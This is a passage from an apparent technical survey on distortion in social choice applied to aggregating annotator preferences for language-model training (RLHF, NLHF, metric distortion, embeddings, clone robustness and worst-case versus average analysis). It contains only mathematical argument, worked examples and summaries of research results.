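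These proofs assume that utilities are linear in the features and that developers can create comparisons to test any combination of features. For a given accuracy, the number of annotators needed to estimate the average and the spread is roughly proportional to the number of features. Estimating finer details of the distribution can require far more annotators. If each annotator answers two comparisons, the bound for estimating the third moment, which describes how lopsided the distribution is, grows as the eleventh power of the number of features.

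Other researchers reach similar conclusions from different models. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot reveal how a person's preferences for different responses are correlated, but best-of-three choices can. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that forced choices also hide how many people would rather not choose, and that better estimation cannot recover this information.

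### Does the limit favour the average?

Anonymous comparisons generally can't reveal average welfare, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves, so we can't justify using the average as the benchmark by saying that existing data can serve it. Ge and colleagues get a more favourable result by assuming that everyone has the same overall strength of preference. Error-free choices can't test that assumption, so a developer who wants the average from such data has to accept a version of equal stakes.

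The guarantees differ, though. NLHF always achieves at least a fraction 1/κ of the best average welfare, however many responses there are. No rule has a comparable guarantee for the worst off. Suppose that one of m responses is safe and gives everyone a utility of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 to one half of the population and 0 to the other half, and the same half gets 0 every time. Every comparison between two responses then splits evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the safe response. Any policy must produce at least one response with a probability of 1/m or less. If that response is the safe one, the worse-off half gets an expected utility of at most 1/(2m), which is 1/m of what the safe response would give them. Average welfare is 1/2 under every policy.

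This is a good reason to aim for the average when a developer has only one anonymous comparison from each person, but a poor reason to judge aggregation rules by the average in general. A second comparison from each person would identify the safe response, as it would the best response in the earlier coin-flip example. Where annotators have already judged many pairs, keeping a random identifier for each person would be an easy way to supply the missing information.

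Researchers can also measure distortion with a welfare function other than the average, using the same worst-case ratio. Armstrong and Mattei cite a proof that, with m options, some voting rule always comes within a factor of order log m of the best Nash welfare, compared with the square root of m for average welfare.

### Is a high average at least necessary?

A more modest defence is the view of Gölz and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that high average welfare is necessary but not sufficient. On this view, a rule that can lose most of the average welfare is bad even if other things matter too.

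Fairness can require choosing a response with a lower average utility. Suppose a prompt asks for a joke, and one possible response mocks a small religious group. Of 100 users, 95 enjoy it and get a utility of 0.6, while the 5 who belong to the group get 0. A harmless joke gives everyone 0.5. The mocking joke has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.50. Nash welfare and maximin rank the harmless joke higher, as does any power mean with p below about 0.28. A power mean with p = 0.5, which gives less priority to the worse off, still ranks the mocking joke higher. Some people would object that all of these calculations count the pleasure of mocking others as a benefit.

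The harmless joke still achieves 88 percent of the best possible average, which is "high" by any reasonable standard, so the defence by Gölz and colleagues holds in this case. It fails if fairness means maximin, but few people would call the maximin outcome in the earlier example fair, because it gave up more than half of the average to help 1 percent of users very slightly.

Using distortion to rank rules is a problem. On this prompt, a rule that chose the mocking joke would have a perfect ratio of 1, and a rule that chose the harmless one would have a worse ratio of 1.14. Either joke is compatible with NLHF's guarantee of 43 percent of the best average at a choice sharpness of 4.6. A large distortion is good evidence against a rule, even for someone who cares about equality, but a small difference in distortion between two rules is almost no evidence of which is fairer.

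## Do preferences over model outputs behave like distances between embeddings?

The guarantees so far allow almost any pattern of utilities, but metric distortion assumes that people and responses are points in a common space. The distance between a person and a response measures how bad the response is for that person, so people prefer the responses closest to them. The goal is to minimize the average distance, and distortion is the average distance to the chosen response divided by the lowest average distance to any available response. The aggregation rule uses only people's preferences, without the locations of the points.

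Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl introduced this version in 2015. It builds on spatial models of elections, in which voters and candidates take positions on political issues. The distances only have to be symmetric, never be negative, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

### Where the factor of three comes from

Suppose two responses, x and y, are one unit apart on a line. Half of the people are at x and vote for it. The other half are at the midpoint, where both responses are equally good, and vote for y. If a rule breaks this tie in favour of y, people's average distance from the chosen response is 3/4. It would have been 1/4 for x, so the ratio is 3. A rule that picks x has the same ratio if the first half are at y instead and the midpoint voters choose x, since the vote is still tied. Tossing a coin gives an expected average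 distance of 1/2 in either case, which reduces the ratio to 2.

The triangle inequality prevents anything worse. Let D be the distance between x and y, and suppose at least half of the people prefer y.

- Anyone who prefers y is at least D/2 away from x, because otherwise the route from x to y through that person would be shorter than D. The average cost of x is therefore at least D/4.
- Anyone who prefers x pays at most D more for y than for x. These people are at most half of the population, so choosing y over x adds at most D/2 to the average cost.

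The average distance to y is thus at most the average distance to x plus D/2, which is at most three times the average distance to x. If a share s of people prefer y, the same argument gives a limit of 2/s − 1, or about 2.33 for a 60–40 vote. This matches the earlier limit for utilities that add up to one. The two assumptions are equivalent for people located between the two responses, since their distances to the responses always add up to D.

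### The best known constants

With more than two responses, the best guarantee for a rule without randomisation is still 3. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl showed that the Copeland rule guarantees 5 and conjectured that 3 was possible. Munagala and Wang improved the guarantee to 2 + √5, or about 4.24, in 2019, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved the conjecture in 2020, five years after it was made.

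Randomised rules can do better. Random dictatorship achieves a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters (Frank, 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*). Researchers once conjectured that the best possible value was 2, but Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no randomised rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126. In 2024, Charikar and three colleagues found a rule that guarantees 2.753. In 2026, Frank and, independently, Ye reached 2.5, and Shah came close to the lower limit in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. The current record is 2.1248, from Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. The main ideas for their analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

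These records require everyone's full ranking, which developers rarely have. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the best randomised guarantees for rules with less information:

| What the rule knows | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Which response wins the majority in each pair | 4 |
| The exact vote shares in each pair | 3 |
| How people rank each set of three responses, in total | 7/3, or about 2.33 |
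| Everyone's full ranking | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Maximal lotteries achieve the distortion of 3 for pairwise vote shares, so NLHF would too if it had no distance limit and annotators made no errors. Cai and colleagues achieve 7/3 by changing the game behind these lotteries. One player draws two responses independently from a distribution, the other player names a single response, and a random person picks the best of the three. Sampling a response from the first player's equilibrium distribution guarantees the 7/3. Annotators could supply the necessary data by picking the best of three responses.

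Reported intensities help less when there are many responses. When annotators must mark strong preferences, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' lower bound on distortion rises from 2 with two responses to 2.996 with 20.

A reward model ranks all responses, whereas most of these theorems concern a single winner. In *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions*, Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha (2026) evaluate a ranking by a weighted sum of distances, with more weight on higher positions. They prove that a distortion of 3 is still achievable if the rule is given each person's weights. If the weights are unknown and differ between people, the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee grows in proportion to the number of responses, even when each person's weights add up to one.

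### The Borda rule and random errors

RLHF gets no comparable guarantee from the metric assumption alone. Without random errors, RLHF's rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule, which has a metric distortion of 2m − 1 with m responses. For example, put x at one end of a line, and put y and eight slightly worse near-copies of y at the other end, one unit away. Ninety percent of people stand at x and rank x first, then y, then the copies. The other 10 percent stand at the midpoint and rank y first, then the copies, then x. Both x and y beat a random rival 90 percent of the time, y because everyone prefers it to its copies. The Borda rule may therefore choose y, whose average distance from people is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for x, a ratio of 19.

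That result depends on everyone consistently preferring y to its near-copies. If these comparisons were coin flips, y would win less than half of its comparisons and x would win easily. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, built errors of this kind into the theory. In their main model, a person at distances d(x) and d(y) ranks x above y with probability

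$$\frac{1}{1+\left(d(x)/d(y)\right)^{\theta}}$$

A higher θ means more reliable choices. The model is a Bradley–Terry model in which utility is minus the logarithm of distance. Choices depend only on the ratio of the distances, so doubling every distance changes neither the choices nor the distortion. This avoids the mismatch between choices and ratios that Alipour and Goyal criticised.

Errors change which rules look good:

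| Rule | Distortion without errors | Distortion with errors, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Bounded by a constant |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | Grows at least as fast as √m |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | Grows at least as fast as the cube root of m |

Plurality Veto gives each response one point per first-place vote, then lets voters in turn remove points from the response they like least. It is one of the rules that achieve the optimal distortion of 3 when votes contain no errors. But both Plurality Veto and random dictatorship rely heavily on first choices, which become unreliable when there are many responses. Even if each bad response has only a small chance of being ranked first by mistake, the chance that one of a hundred will be is large. With 101 responses and θ = 2, random dictatorship has a distortion of at least 6. The Borda rule and Copeland average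 over many comparisons, so such mistakes matter less.

For RLHF this is better than the classical bound, although Borda's distortion grows again when θ is above 2, and at θ = 4 it grows like √m. The model also predicts that, at θ = 2, an annotator picks the closer of two responses 80 percent of the time whether the distances are 1 and 2 or 0.01 and 0.02. But annotators probably find it harder to choose between two nearly perfect responses than between a fair one and a poor one.

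### What the triangle inequality demands of people

Suppose Ben likes both x and y, and Ann likes x. The distance from Ann to y can't exceed the detour through x and Ben:

$$d(\text{Ann},y)\ \le\ d(\text{Ann},x)+d(\text{Ben},x)+d(\text{Ben},y)$$

If each distance on the right is 0.1, Ann's cost for y is at most 0.3, so she has to like y fairly well too. A table of people's costs can come from distances exactly when the inequality holds for every pair of people and every pair of responses.

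It fails for some prompts. Suppose 100 people ask a model what a certain novel is like, and 60 of them have read it. Their costs, from 0 for an ideal response to 1 for a useless or harmful one, might be as follows.

| | Review that hides the ending | Review that reveals the ending | Publication date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who have read the novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 40 who have not | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
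| Average | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Both groups like the first review, and those who have read the novel also like the second, revealing one. For those who haven't read it, the triangle inequality then limits the cost of the second review to 0.20, but the actual cost is 1. The bound on distortion also fails. The second review is the Condorcet winner, with 60 percent of the vote against either rival, so its overall cost should be at most 2.33 times the lowest, but it is 5.4 times the lowest.

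One group cares a great deal about something the other ignores, but in a common space everyone measures distance the same way. Similar cases arise whenever a response contains something only some people object to, such as an insult, an allergen in a recipe or a step that requires good eyesight.

Cai and colleagues defend the metric assumption on the grounds that a good rule has to do well in every metric space that fits the votes, so nobody has to assume a particular one. That answers doubts about which space is right, but in the novel example no metric space fits the costs.

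A defender of the metric assumption could still make the triangle inequality hold by adding 0.4 to every cost in the table. Like the earlier shifts of the zero, this leaves choices that depend on differences unchanged, but the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.7. Adding a large enough constant makes any table of costs satisfy the inequality, so comparisons alone can never refute the metric assumption. The assumption rules something out only when combined with a claim about what a cost of zero means, for example that the response is ideal for that person.

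### Do text embeddings supply the distances?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, placing it as a point in a space with many dimensions. Developers usually train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If people preferred texts closer to their own views in this space, embeddings would supply the distances that the theory leaves unknown.

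In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) argue that standard embeddings measure the wrong kind of similarity. In one of their examples, a participant writes that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but the new text has a similarity of 0.87 to the original. A paraphrase that keeps the opinion scores only 0.82.

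We can divide an embedding space into directions that carry opinions and values and directions that carry wording and style. Cosine similarity counts both equally. People who share an opinion often use similar words, so an embedding can predict preferences fairly well on ordinary data even if it mostly responds to wording.

To test this, they used 11 datasets from online deliberations and surveys, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Each test took a participant's own text and two statements the participant had rated, and checked whether the embedding placed the preferred statement closer to the text. Guessing would be right half the time. They also had a language model rewrite participants' texts to create 875 hard cases like the one about religion, where the statement with the most similar wording expresses the opposite view.

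| Method | Accuracy on participants' ratings | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard embedding (sentence-T5-XL) | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Same embedding, retrained on artificial hard cases | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Distance fitted to votes on each topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Inner product fitted to votes on each topic | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Three other widely used embedding models did worse, scoring 58 to 60 percent on participants' ratings and 6 to 27 percent on the hard cases. So standard embeddings track preferences only weakly, and they often fail when wording and opinion conflict.

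The artificial cases used for retraining covered 2,000 political and social issues, and none came from the 11 datasets. Retraining on them helped a lot with hard cases but added only 3.4 points on real ratings. Learning from votes on the topic itself helped much more. Blair and colleagues left the embedding unchanged and used these votes to learn which 20 or so directions mattered for each topic. About 50 labelled examples were enough to outperform the retrained embedding. This suggests that the embedding already contains much of the relevant information, but that the right distance varies by topic.

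The last two rows of the table bear on the metric assumption. An inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the results, isn't a distance, but it predicted participants' real ratings as well as distance did. Distance was clearly better only on the hard cases, where the correct answer came from the rewriting instructions rather than a person's rating. These results give little evidence that people's preferences behave like distances in particular.

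Even if the fitted model were accurate, the metric bounds would still be in doubt. The model uses squared distance, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. With squared distances, the ratio in the two-response example rises from 3 to 5. Blair and colleagues also tested mainly how each participant ranks statements. They did not establish whether a distance of 0.2 is equally bad for two people, which matters when averaging distances across people. Finally, their participants judged opinions on public issues, and preferences between two answers to a coding question may depend on different things.

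### Utilities that are linear in an embedding

The linear model mentioned earlier makes the weaker assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's d features, with weights that can differ from person to person. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies distortion under this assumption. In the paper, features and weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and each person's list of weights must be a mixture of the responses' feature lists.

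The resulting bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of responses. For example, one rule shortlists the top-scoring response for each feature, so the shortlist has at most one response per feature. It then picks the shortlisted response with the most first-place votes.

1. Each person's weights add up to 1, so at least one feature has a weight of 1/d or more.
2. Because the person's weights are a mixture of the responses' features, the shortlisted response for that feature scores at least 1/d on it. The person's favourite on the shortlist therefore has a utility of at least 1/d².
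3. The shortlist has at most d responses, so the winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the people.

The winner's average welfare is therefore at least 1/d³. Nobody's utility can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most d³. No deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below order d². For randomised rules, the best possible guarantee is of order √d with access to the features, and order d is still achievable without it.

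This is an advantage for language models, which can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. Bounds that grow with that number are useless, but d stays fixed as responses are added. The guarantees are still weak, though. The bound proved for the best randomised rule is 2√d, which is about 9 for 20 features and 63 for 1,000. These bounds also assume that people rank responses without errors, so they don't use what errors indicate about how strongly people prefer one response to another.

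Because each response's features must add up to 1, no response can score higher than another on every feature, so an answer can't be both clearer and more accurate unless it is worse in some other way. Without this requirement, two features reproduce the novel example exactly: how useful a response is to people who have read the book, and how useful it is to people who haven't. The review that hides the ending scores 0.90 and 0.95 on these features, for a total of 1.85. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik point out that under their assumptions, 1 minus a person's utility satisfies the triangle inequality. Their model therefore excludes the novel example for the same reason that metric distortion does.

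The paper also presents algorithms for a particular set of votes. Each vote rules out some weights the person might have. For every response, linear programming finds the worst welfare ratio among the weights that remain, and the algorithm picks the response whose worst ratio is lowest. Another version finds the best lottery over responses. Both can work from pairwise comparisons, so annotators wouldn't have to rank every response.

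The experiments used samples of 100 voters and 25 films from MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films by 1,000 users. They also used a dataset in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion, with features taken from a language model's embedding. On both datasets, the new algorithms had lower worst-case distortion than every other rule tested, and their lead seemed to grow with the number of features. Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features rose, although the theoretical bounds rise. Choosing the response with the most first-place votes also came surprisingly close to the best welfare.

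These results suggest that the theoretical worst cases are rare in such data. But they don't test whether people's utilities are linear. In the film data, for example, both the features and the voters' weights came from fitting a linear model to the ratings.

### Near-duplicate responses

Distances also matter for a problem that voting theorists call clones. A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions of an answer in the data reflects how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as it reflects what people want.

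In the Borda example above, eight near-copies of y were enough to make it tie with a far better response. Clones can also change the outcome when people choose between them at random. Suppose that x beats both y and z in 60 percent of comparisons, and that y beats z in 75 percent. Averaged over both rivals, x's win rate is 60 percent and y's is 57.5 percent, so x gets the highest reward. Adding a paraphrase of z leaves x's average at 60 percent, but y now has two rivals that it beats 75 percent of the time, so its average rises to 63.3 percent. RLHF would then give y the highest reward, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

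In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard method of fitting rewards has this flaw and proposed a fix. Each response gets a weight w equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison between y and z then counts in proportion to w(y) × w(z). In the example, if x, y and z each start with a third of the space, z and its paraphrase split z's third. Together they count as much as z did alone, so x stays ahead by 60 percent to 57.5 percent.

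Procaccia and colleagues proved that with these weights, adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes any reward. In a case study that used answers to a single prompt and language models as annotators, clones affected the standard method much more than the weighted one. NLHF offers only partial protection because, according to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are.

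The repair depends on how distance is measured, because its proof assumes that close neighbours in the space have similar win rates. In a standard embedding, "religion has no place in politics" and "religion has a place in politics" are closer together than two paraphrases of the same opinion. The weighting would treat these opposing statements as near-duplicates and reduce the influence of both. A preference-based embedding would be safer, but learning one requires the same kind of data that the developer is trying to aggregate. The weights also favour isolated responses, since a strange answer with no close neighbours can account for a large share of the space.

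Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik note that linear utilities avoid part of the problem. A copy has the same features as the original, so adding it gives no new information about people's weights and doesn't worsen a bound that depends only on d. But some rules still do badly when copies are added, including one that is nearly optimal when utilities add up to one.

### When a metric bound is informative

A bound on the ratio of costs is useful only if the best response is good for most people. Suppose costs run from 0 to 1 and the best response has an average cost of 0.05. A rule with a metric distortion of 3 then guarantees an average cost of at most 0.15. But if the best response has an average cost above 1/3, the guarantee allows any outcome. In the original 60/40 population, where costs are 1 minus utility, A has an average cost of 0.36. Three times that is 1.08, which is above the maximum, so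 a factor of 3 allows even a response that is useless to everyone.

Metric bounds are therefore not very informative for the most divisive prompts, where the choice of aggregation rule matters most. They are more informative for prompts with a response that suits nearly everyone, such as the review that hides the ending. But the triangle inequality is also most likely to fail on these prompts, because it restricts people's costs most tightly when several of those costs are close to zero.

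Some people can also lose much of their utility even when the cost ratio is low. According to Cai and colleagues, Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy proved in 2018 that a rule with metric distortion D for the average cost has distortion at most D + 2 for many other measures, including the cost to the worst-off person. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which one safe response gives everyone a utility of 1/2 and no rule can protect the worst off. A person whose utility falls from 1/2 to 0 loses all of it, but their cost only doubles, from 1/2 to 1.

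A developer who wanted to rely on a metric bound could test the assumption on a sample of prompts. Several annotators would rate the same responses on a scale where zero cost means an ideal answer, and the developer would count how often Ann's cost for a response exceeds the limit set by Ben's. The test assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way, which comparisons can't confirm, but frequent violations would still be a good reason to ignore the bound. Even if violations were rare, the bound would apply to the trained model only to the extent that training can reach the response the rule selects. The metric theorems assume a rule can choose any response, while a trained model has to stay close to its reference policy.

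## Should the worst case decide between aggregation rules?

Assumptions about distances, linear utilities or utilities that add up to one all limit which populations count. Within those limits, a rule's distortion depends only on the population in which it does worst, however rare that population is. Even Boutilier and colleagues, who proved some of the main worst-case results, called the worst-case model the "least practical" of the three in their paper.

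### Two different worst cases

Boutilier and colleagues start from a fixed set of votes, D, and ask how much welfare a choice could lose in any population that would have voted that way. The distortion of a rule, as Gölz and colleagues define it for training methods, also takes the worst case over the votes:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{D}\ \mathrm{dist}(f,D)$$

A rule's worst-case distortion can be much higher than the largest distortion possible given the votes a developer has collected. With two responses, annotators who make no errors, and each annotator's utilities adding up to one, the earlier bound on majority rule's distortion is 2/s − 1, where s is the winner's share of the vote. The worst case is a tied vote, which gives a distortion of 3. With a 90–10 vote, the loss is at most a factor of 1.22.

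Random errors make the data even more informative. With two responses and β = 5, the earlier maximum regret of 0.21 applies only when the comparisons split evenly. The maximum falls as the margin grows, and it reaches zero when one response wins about 63 percent of comparisons. Beyond that point, the winner must have the higher average utility. In the original 60/40 population, A wins 62.4 percent of comparisons. At that win rate, the regret from choosing A is at most 0.014, which occurs when 73 percent of people prefer A by 0.35 and 27 percent prefer B by 1.

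A developer who already has the comparisons should care about dist(f, D). Boutilier and colleagues showed that linear programming can find the lottery over responses that minimises it for any set of rankings, and the algorithms of Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik do the same for linear utilities. The overall figure, dist(f), is useful to someone who must choose a method before seeing the data.

### The case for a guarantee

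AI developers often choose one training method and apply it to a huge number of prompts, knowing little about how users' preferences differ on each one. They can use a worst-case bound without estimating how common each kind of population is. If a method delivers at least 40 percent of the best achievable welfare on every prompt, it also delivers at least 40 percent of the best achievable total, whatever the mix of prompts.

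The bound also still holds when the users change. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) describes an official who picks a voting rule for a municipality for years to come, while its demographics shift. The same concern arises when one group tests a model and another group uses it. The groupwise bound that Brodkey and colleagues seek would also protect small groups that barely affect an overall average.

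Worst-case analysis is also good at finding faults. The exponential loss that Gölz and colleagues found for RLHF helped identify a specific cause that developers can address, the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Simulations on ordinary data might never have revealed the problem.

The approach still requires the analyst to assume which populations are possible, and the answer can depend heavily on that assumption.

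### What the yardstick recommends

One way to test worst-case distortion as a yardstick is to look at which rules do best on it. In the classical setting, people rank m responses without error and each person's utilities add up to one. The best deterministic rule by this measure is plurality, which picks the response with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ranking. Its distortion is of order m², and no deterministic rule can improve on that order. The Borda rule and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner have unbounded distortion.

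In their survey, Anshelevich and colleagues sketch a two-step proof of the upper bound for plurality. With m responses, the winner must be the favourite of at least 1/m of the people. Each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m, because a person's favourite can't be worth less than their average. The winner's average welfare is therefore at least 1/m², and no response can have an average above 1.

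An example with ten responses shows why the other rules do so badly. Nine equal groups each have a different favourite, and everybody ranks the tenth response second. In practice, the favourites might be answers written for particular audiences, and the tenth a plain answer that suits everyone fairly well. The plain answer beats each favourite by eight votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins the Borda count. The rankings fit all of these utilities:

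| Possible utilities | Average welfare of the plain answer | Average welfare of a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 1 for their favourite, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0.11 |
| Everyone: 0.5 for their favourite, 0.5 for the plain answer | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| One group: 0.1 for everything. Others: 0.5 for their favourite, 0.5 for the plain answer | 0.46 | 0.01 for the first group's favourite |

In the first row, the plain answer is worthless, so any rule that picks it has an infinite ratio. The last row is the worst case for picking a favourite, with a ratio of 41. Picking a favourite is therefore better by worst-case distortion. But if people value only their top two responses, the plain answer is better whenever a second choice is worth more than a ninth of a first choice.

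The advice follows because an annotator's first choice must have a utility of at least 1/m, while every lower choice could have none. There is therefore no reason for a rule designed for the worst case to use anything but first choices.

This is poor advice for language models, which can produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose 98 percent of annotators give a utility of 1 to each of 99 near-copies of a good answer, and the other 2 percent give a utility of 1 only to a different answer. The near-copies split the first-place votes, getting about 1 percent each, so plurality picks the different answer, whose total utility is 49 times lower. Voting theorists call this the spoiler effect. Assuming that each annotator's utilities add up to one hides the effect, because someone who likes 99 responses equally can then give each only about 0.01.

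A trained model can randomise, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that even the best lottery loses a factor of order √m for some rankings of m responses. With 100 responses, suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of those favourites a probability of 10 percent or less. Suppose the group that prefers it gives it a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives all 100 responses 0.01. This favourite then has an average welfare of 0.109, while every other response has 0.009. The lottery's average welfare is at most 0.019, so the favourite's is at least 5.7 times as high.

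Later work found a rule that matches the order of √m. A simpler rule by Boutilier and colleagues comes close. Half of the time it picks a response uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to a score that gives 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. For 100 responses, its distortion is proven to be at most about 47. That guarantee is of little use to a developer, who would have to ignore the annotators half of the time to get it. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) makes the related argument that even someone who accepts the worst case as the yardstick should not settle for bounds on growth rates, because the hidden constants can matter a lot.

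Gölz and colleagues themselves criticise the classical framework for "unreasonably high distortion, and some unnatural prescriptions", with plurality as their main example. They suggest that this is partly why theorists turned to metric distortion. They responded by keeping the worst case and changing what can be learned from the votes.

### Random errors repair much of the advice

In the first row of the table, people care only about their favourite and are indifferent among the other nine responses, yet they all rank the plain answer second. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a response could win consistently only if somebody valued it. Comparisons among those nine would be coin flips, and at β = 5 the plain answer would win only 44.5 percent of its comparisons with each favourite. Neither the Borda rule nor a Condorcet method would then pick it.

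Alipour and Goyal worked out how much this changes the ranking of rules. In the table, κ is the quantity from NLHF's guarantee and is about 2.5 at β = 5.

| Rule | No errors, utilities add up to one | Random errors, utilities between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Order m² | At least about half of m or of e^β, whichever is smaller |
| Random dictatorship | Order m^1.5 | Close to m or worse when β is large |
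| Borda | Unbounded | At most 2κ |
| Copeland | Unbounded | At most 2κ |
| Maximal lottery | Unbounded | κ |

Plurality drops from first place to near the bottom. In the example with 99 near-copies, it still picks the wrong answer at β = 5, because that answer gets 1.2 percent of first-place votes and each copy gets only 1.0 percent. The Borda rule can't lose more than a factor of about 5 there, however many copies there are.

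Alipour and Goyal compare their approach to smoothed analysis, a method from computer science in which an adversary picks the worst input and chance then disturbs it slightly. In their approach, the adversary picks the utilities and the annotators' errors are the random disturbance. Since this is still a worst-case analysis, the strange advice about plurality is a better argument against combining worst cases with votes that carry no information about intensity than against worst cases in general.

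But the repair works only if indifferent people choose at random. Suppose annotators who see no difference between two responses always pick the shorter one. Then a short, worthless answer can come second in everyone's ranking, just as in the first row of the table. Habits like this bring back the classical worst case, and collecting more comparisons doesn't prevent it.

### Averages need a prior

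The obvious alternative is to judge a rule by its average performance. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utilities people might have. Boutilier and colleagues use the prior described earlier, in which people's utilities are independent draws from one distribution that favours no response. When that distribution is uniform, the Borda rule gives the highest average welfare.

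They also simulated 1,000 electorates of 100 people with uniform utilities. With ten options, the Borda rule lost 0.36 percent of the best achievable welfare on average and never more than about 10 percent, even though its distortion is unbounded in the classical worst case. Armstrong and Mattei cite other experiments, with voters and options as points in a space, in which the Borda rule also typically gives much higher welfare than its rivals.

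These averages look better than they are because the responses in this model differ little in welfare. When 100 people's utilities are independent and uniform, every response has an average welfare close to 0.5, and the best of ten has about 0.54, so picking at random would lose only about 8 percent. With 10,000 people it would lose less than 1 percent, because individual differences average out.

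Assuming independence also removes the problem that distortion was meant to measure. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that with two responses, majority rule maximises expected welfare for every distribution of this kind, because the people on each side of the vote have the same amount at stake on average. In the 60/40 population they don't, and majority rule chooses the response with lower welfare. A prior that treats people as independent draws gives almost no probability to populations where a large group with mild preferences faces a small group with strong ones.

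Gonczarowski and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work. Some responses are simply better than others, and a person's utilities for similar responses tend to be correlated.

### Binomial voting

Their paper still tries to reduce the dependence on the prior. It takes the expectation over utilities but keeps the worst case over rankings, so its guarantees hold for whatever rankings people submit. They justify this on the grounds that rankings become public after an election while utilities never do. A developer can likewise check an expected loss against the comparisons it has collected.

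The rule they propose, binomial voting, gives a response in place k of a ranking this many points:

$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{m}\binom{m}{\ell}$$

With four responses, binomial voting gives scores of 15, 11, 5 and 1, from first place to last. Dividing a score by 2^m (here 16) gives the probability that the person values the response in that place above the median utility; this is exact for continuous distributions. Binomial voting therefore picks the response that the most people are expected to value above the median. With ten responses, the top three places get almost the same score, and so do the bottom three.

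The rule can be applied without knowing the distribution. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, it achieves at least ν/2 of the best expected welfare, which is a quarter for uniform utilities. This holds because a response beats the median for half of the people on average, so the winner beats it for at least half, and each of those people gets at least ν.

A response drawn at random also has an even chance of being worth at least ν to each person, so it meets the same guarantee. Binomial voting probably does better in most cases, but the bound alone is no evidence that it makes good use of the votes. The guarantee is also trivial when the median is zero, as it might be for a technical question where most candidate answers are useless to most people.

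Other results in the paper suggest that a strong guarantee requires a prior, since no rule achieves a fixed fraction of the best expected welfare for every distribution. Even a good estimate of the distribution may not be enough, because a rule that is optimal for one distribution can do arbitrarily badly on another that is almost identical. The Borda rule is a partial exception, since it is nearly optimal for distributions close enough to uniform.

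### When the average is bad too

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, average over both utilities and rankings and still find high distortion. They define distortion as the expected welfare of the best response divided by the expected welfare of the response a rule picks. For every voting rule, including randomised ones, some distribution makes this ratio of order m, where m is the number of responses. Picking a response at random has a ratio of at most m, so it is close to optimal on this measure.

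The distribution behind the result gives each person a utility of 1 for each response with probability 1/(nm), and 0 otherwise, where n is the number of people and m is the number of responses. With 3,000 people and 100 responses, the table of 300,000 utilities contains a single 1 on average. One person would benefit from one response, and everybody else ranks the responses at random, so the votes can't reveal which response would benefit that person. If utilities are uniformly distributed instead, even picking a response at random loses at most a factor of 2.

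So this "average" distortion still takes a worst case, over distributions instead of populations. In the bad distribution, the choice of response hardly matters, because no response benefits more than a handful of people in 3,000. The ratio is high because it divides one tiny number by another, which was also a problem with the worst populations for NLHF.

Caragiannis and Fehrs prefer to collect better data. They show that when utilities are either 0 or 1, asking each person to score just one response is enough to keep the average loss within a constant factor. This assumes that different people's scores are comparable.

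Boutilier and colleagues suggest another way to avoid guessing a prior, which is to measure utilities for a sample of populations and choose the scoring rule that works best on the sample. They expect this to be the most useful of their three models. The number of sampled populations the method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of responses. It is hard to apply to annotator feedback because it requires measured utilities, and distortion became popular because those are hard to get. But a developer would need them only for a sample and could use ordinary comparisons for everything else.

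### Annotators who care about others

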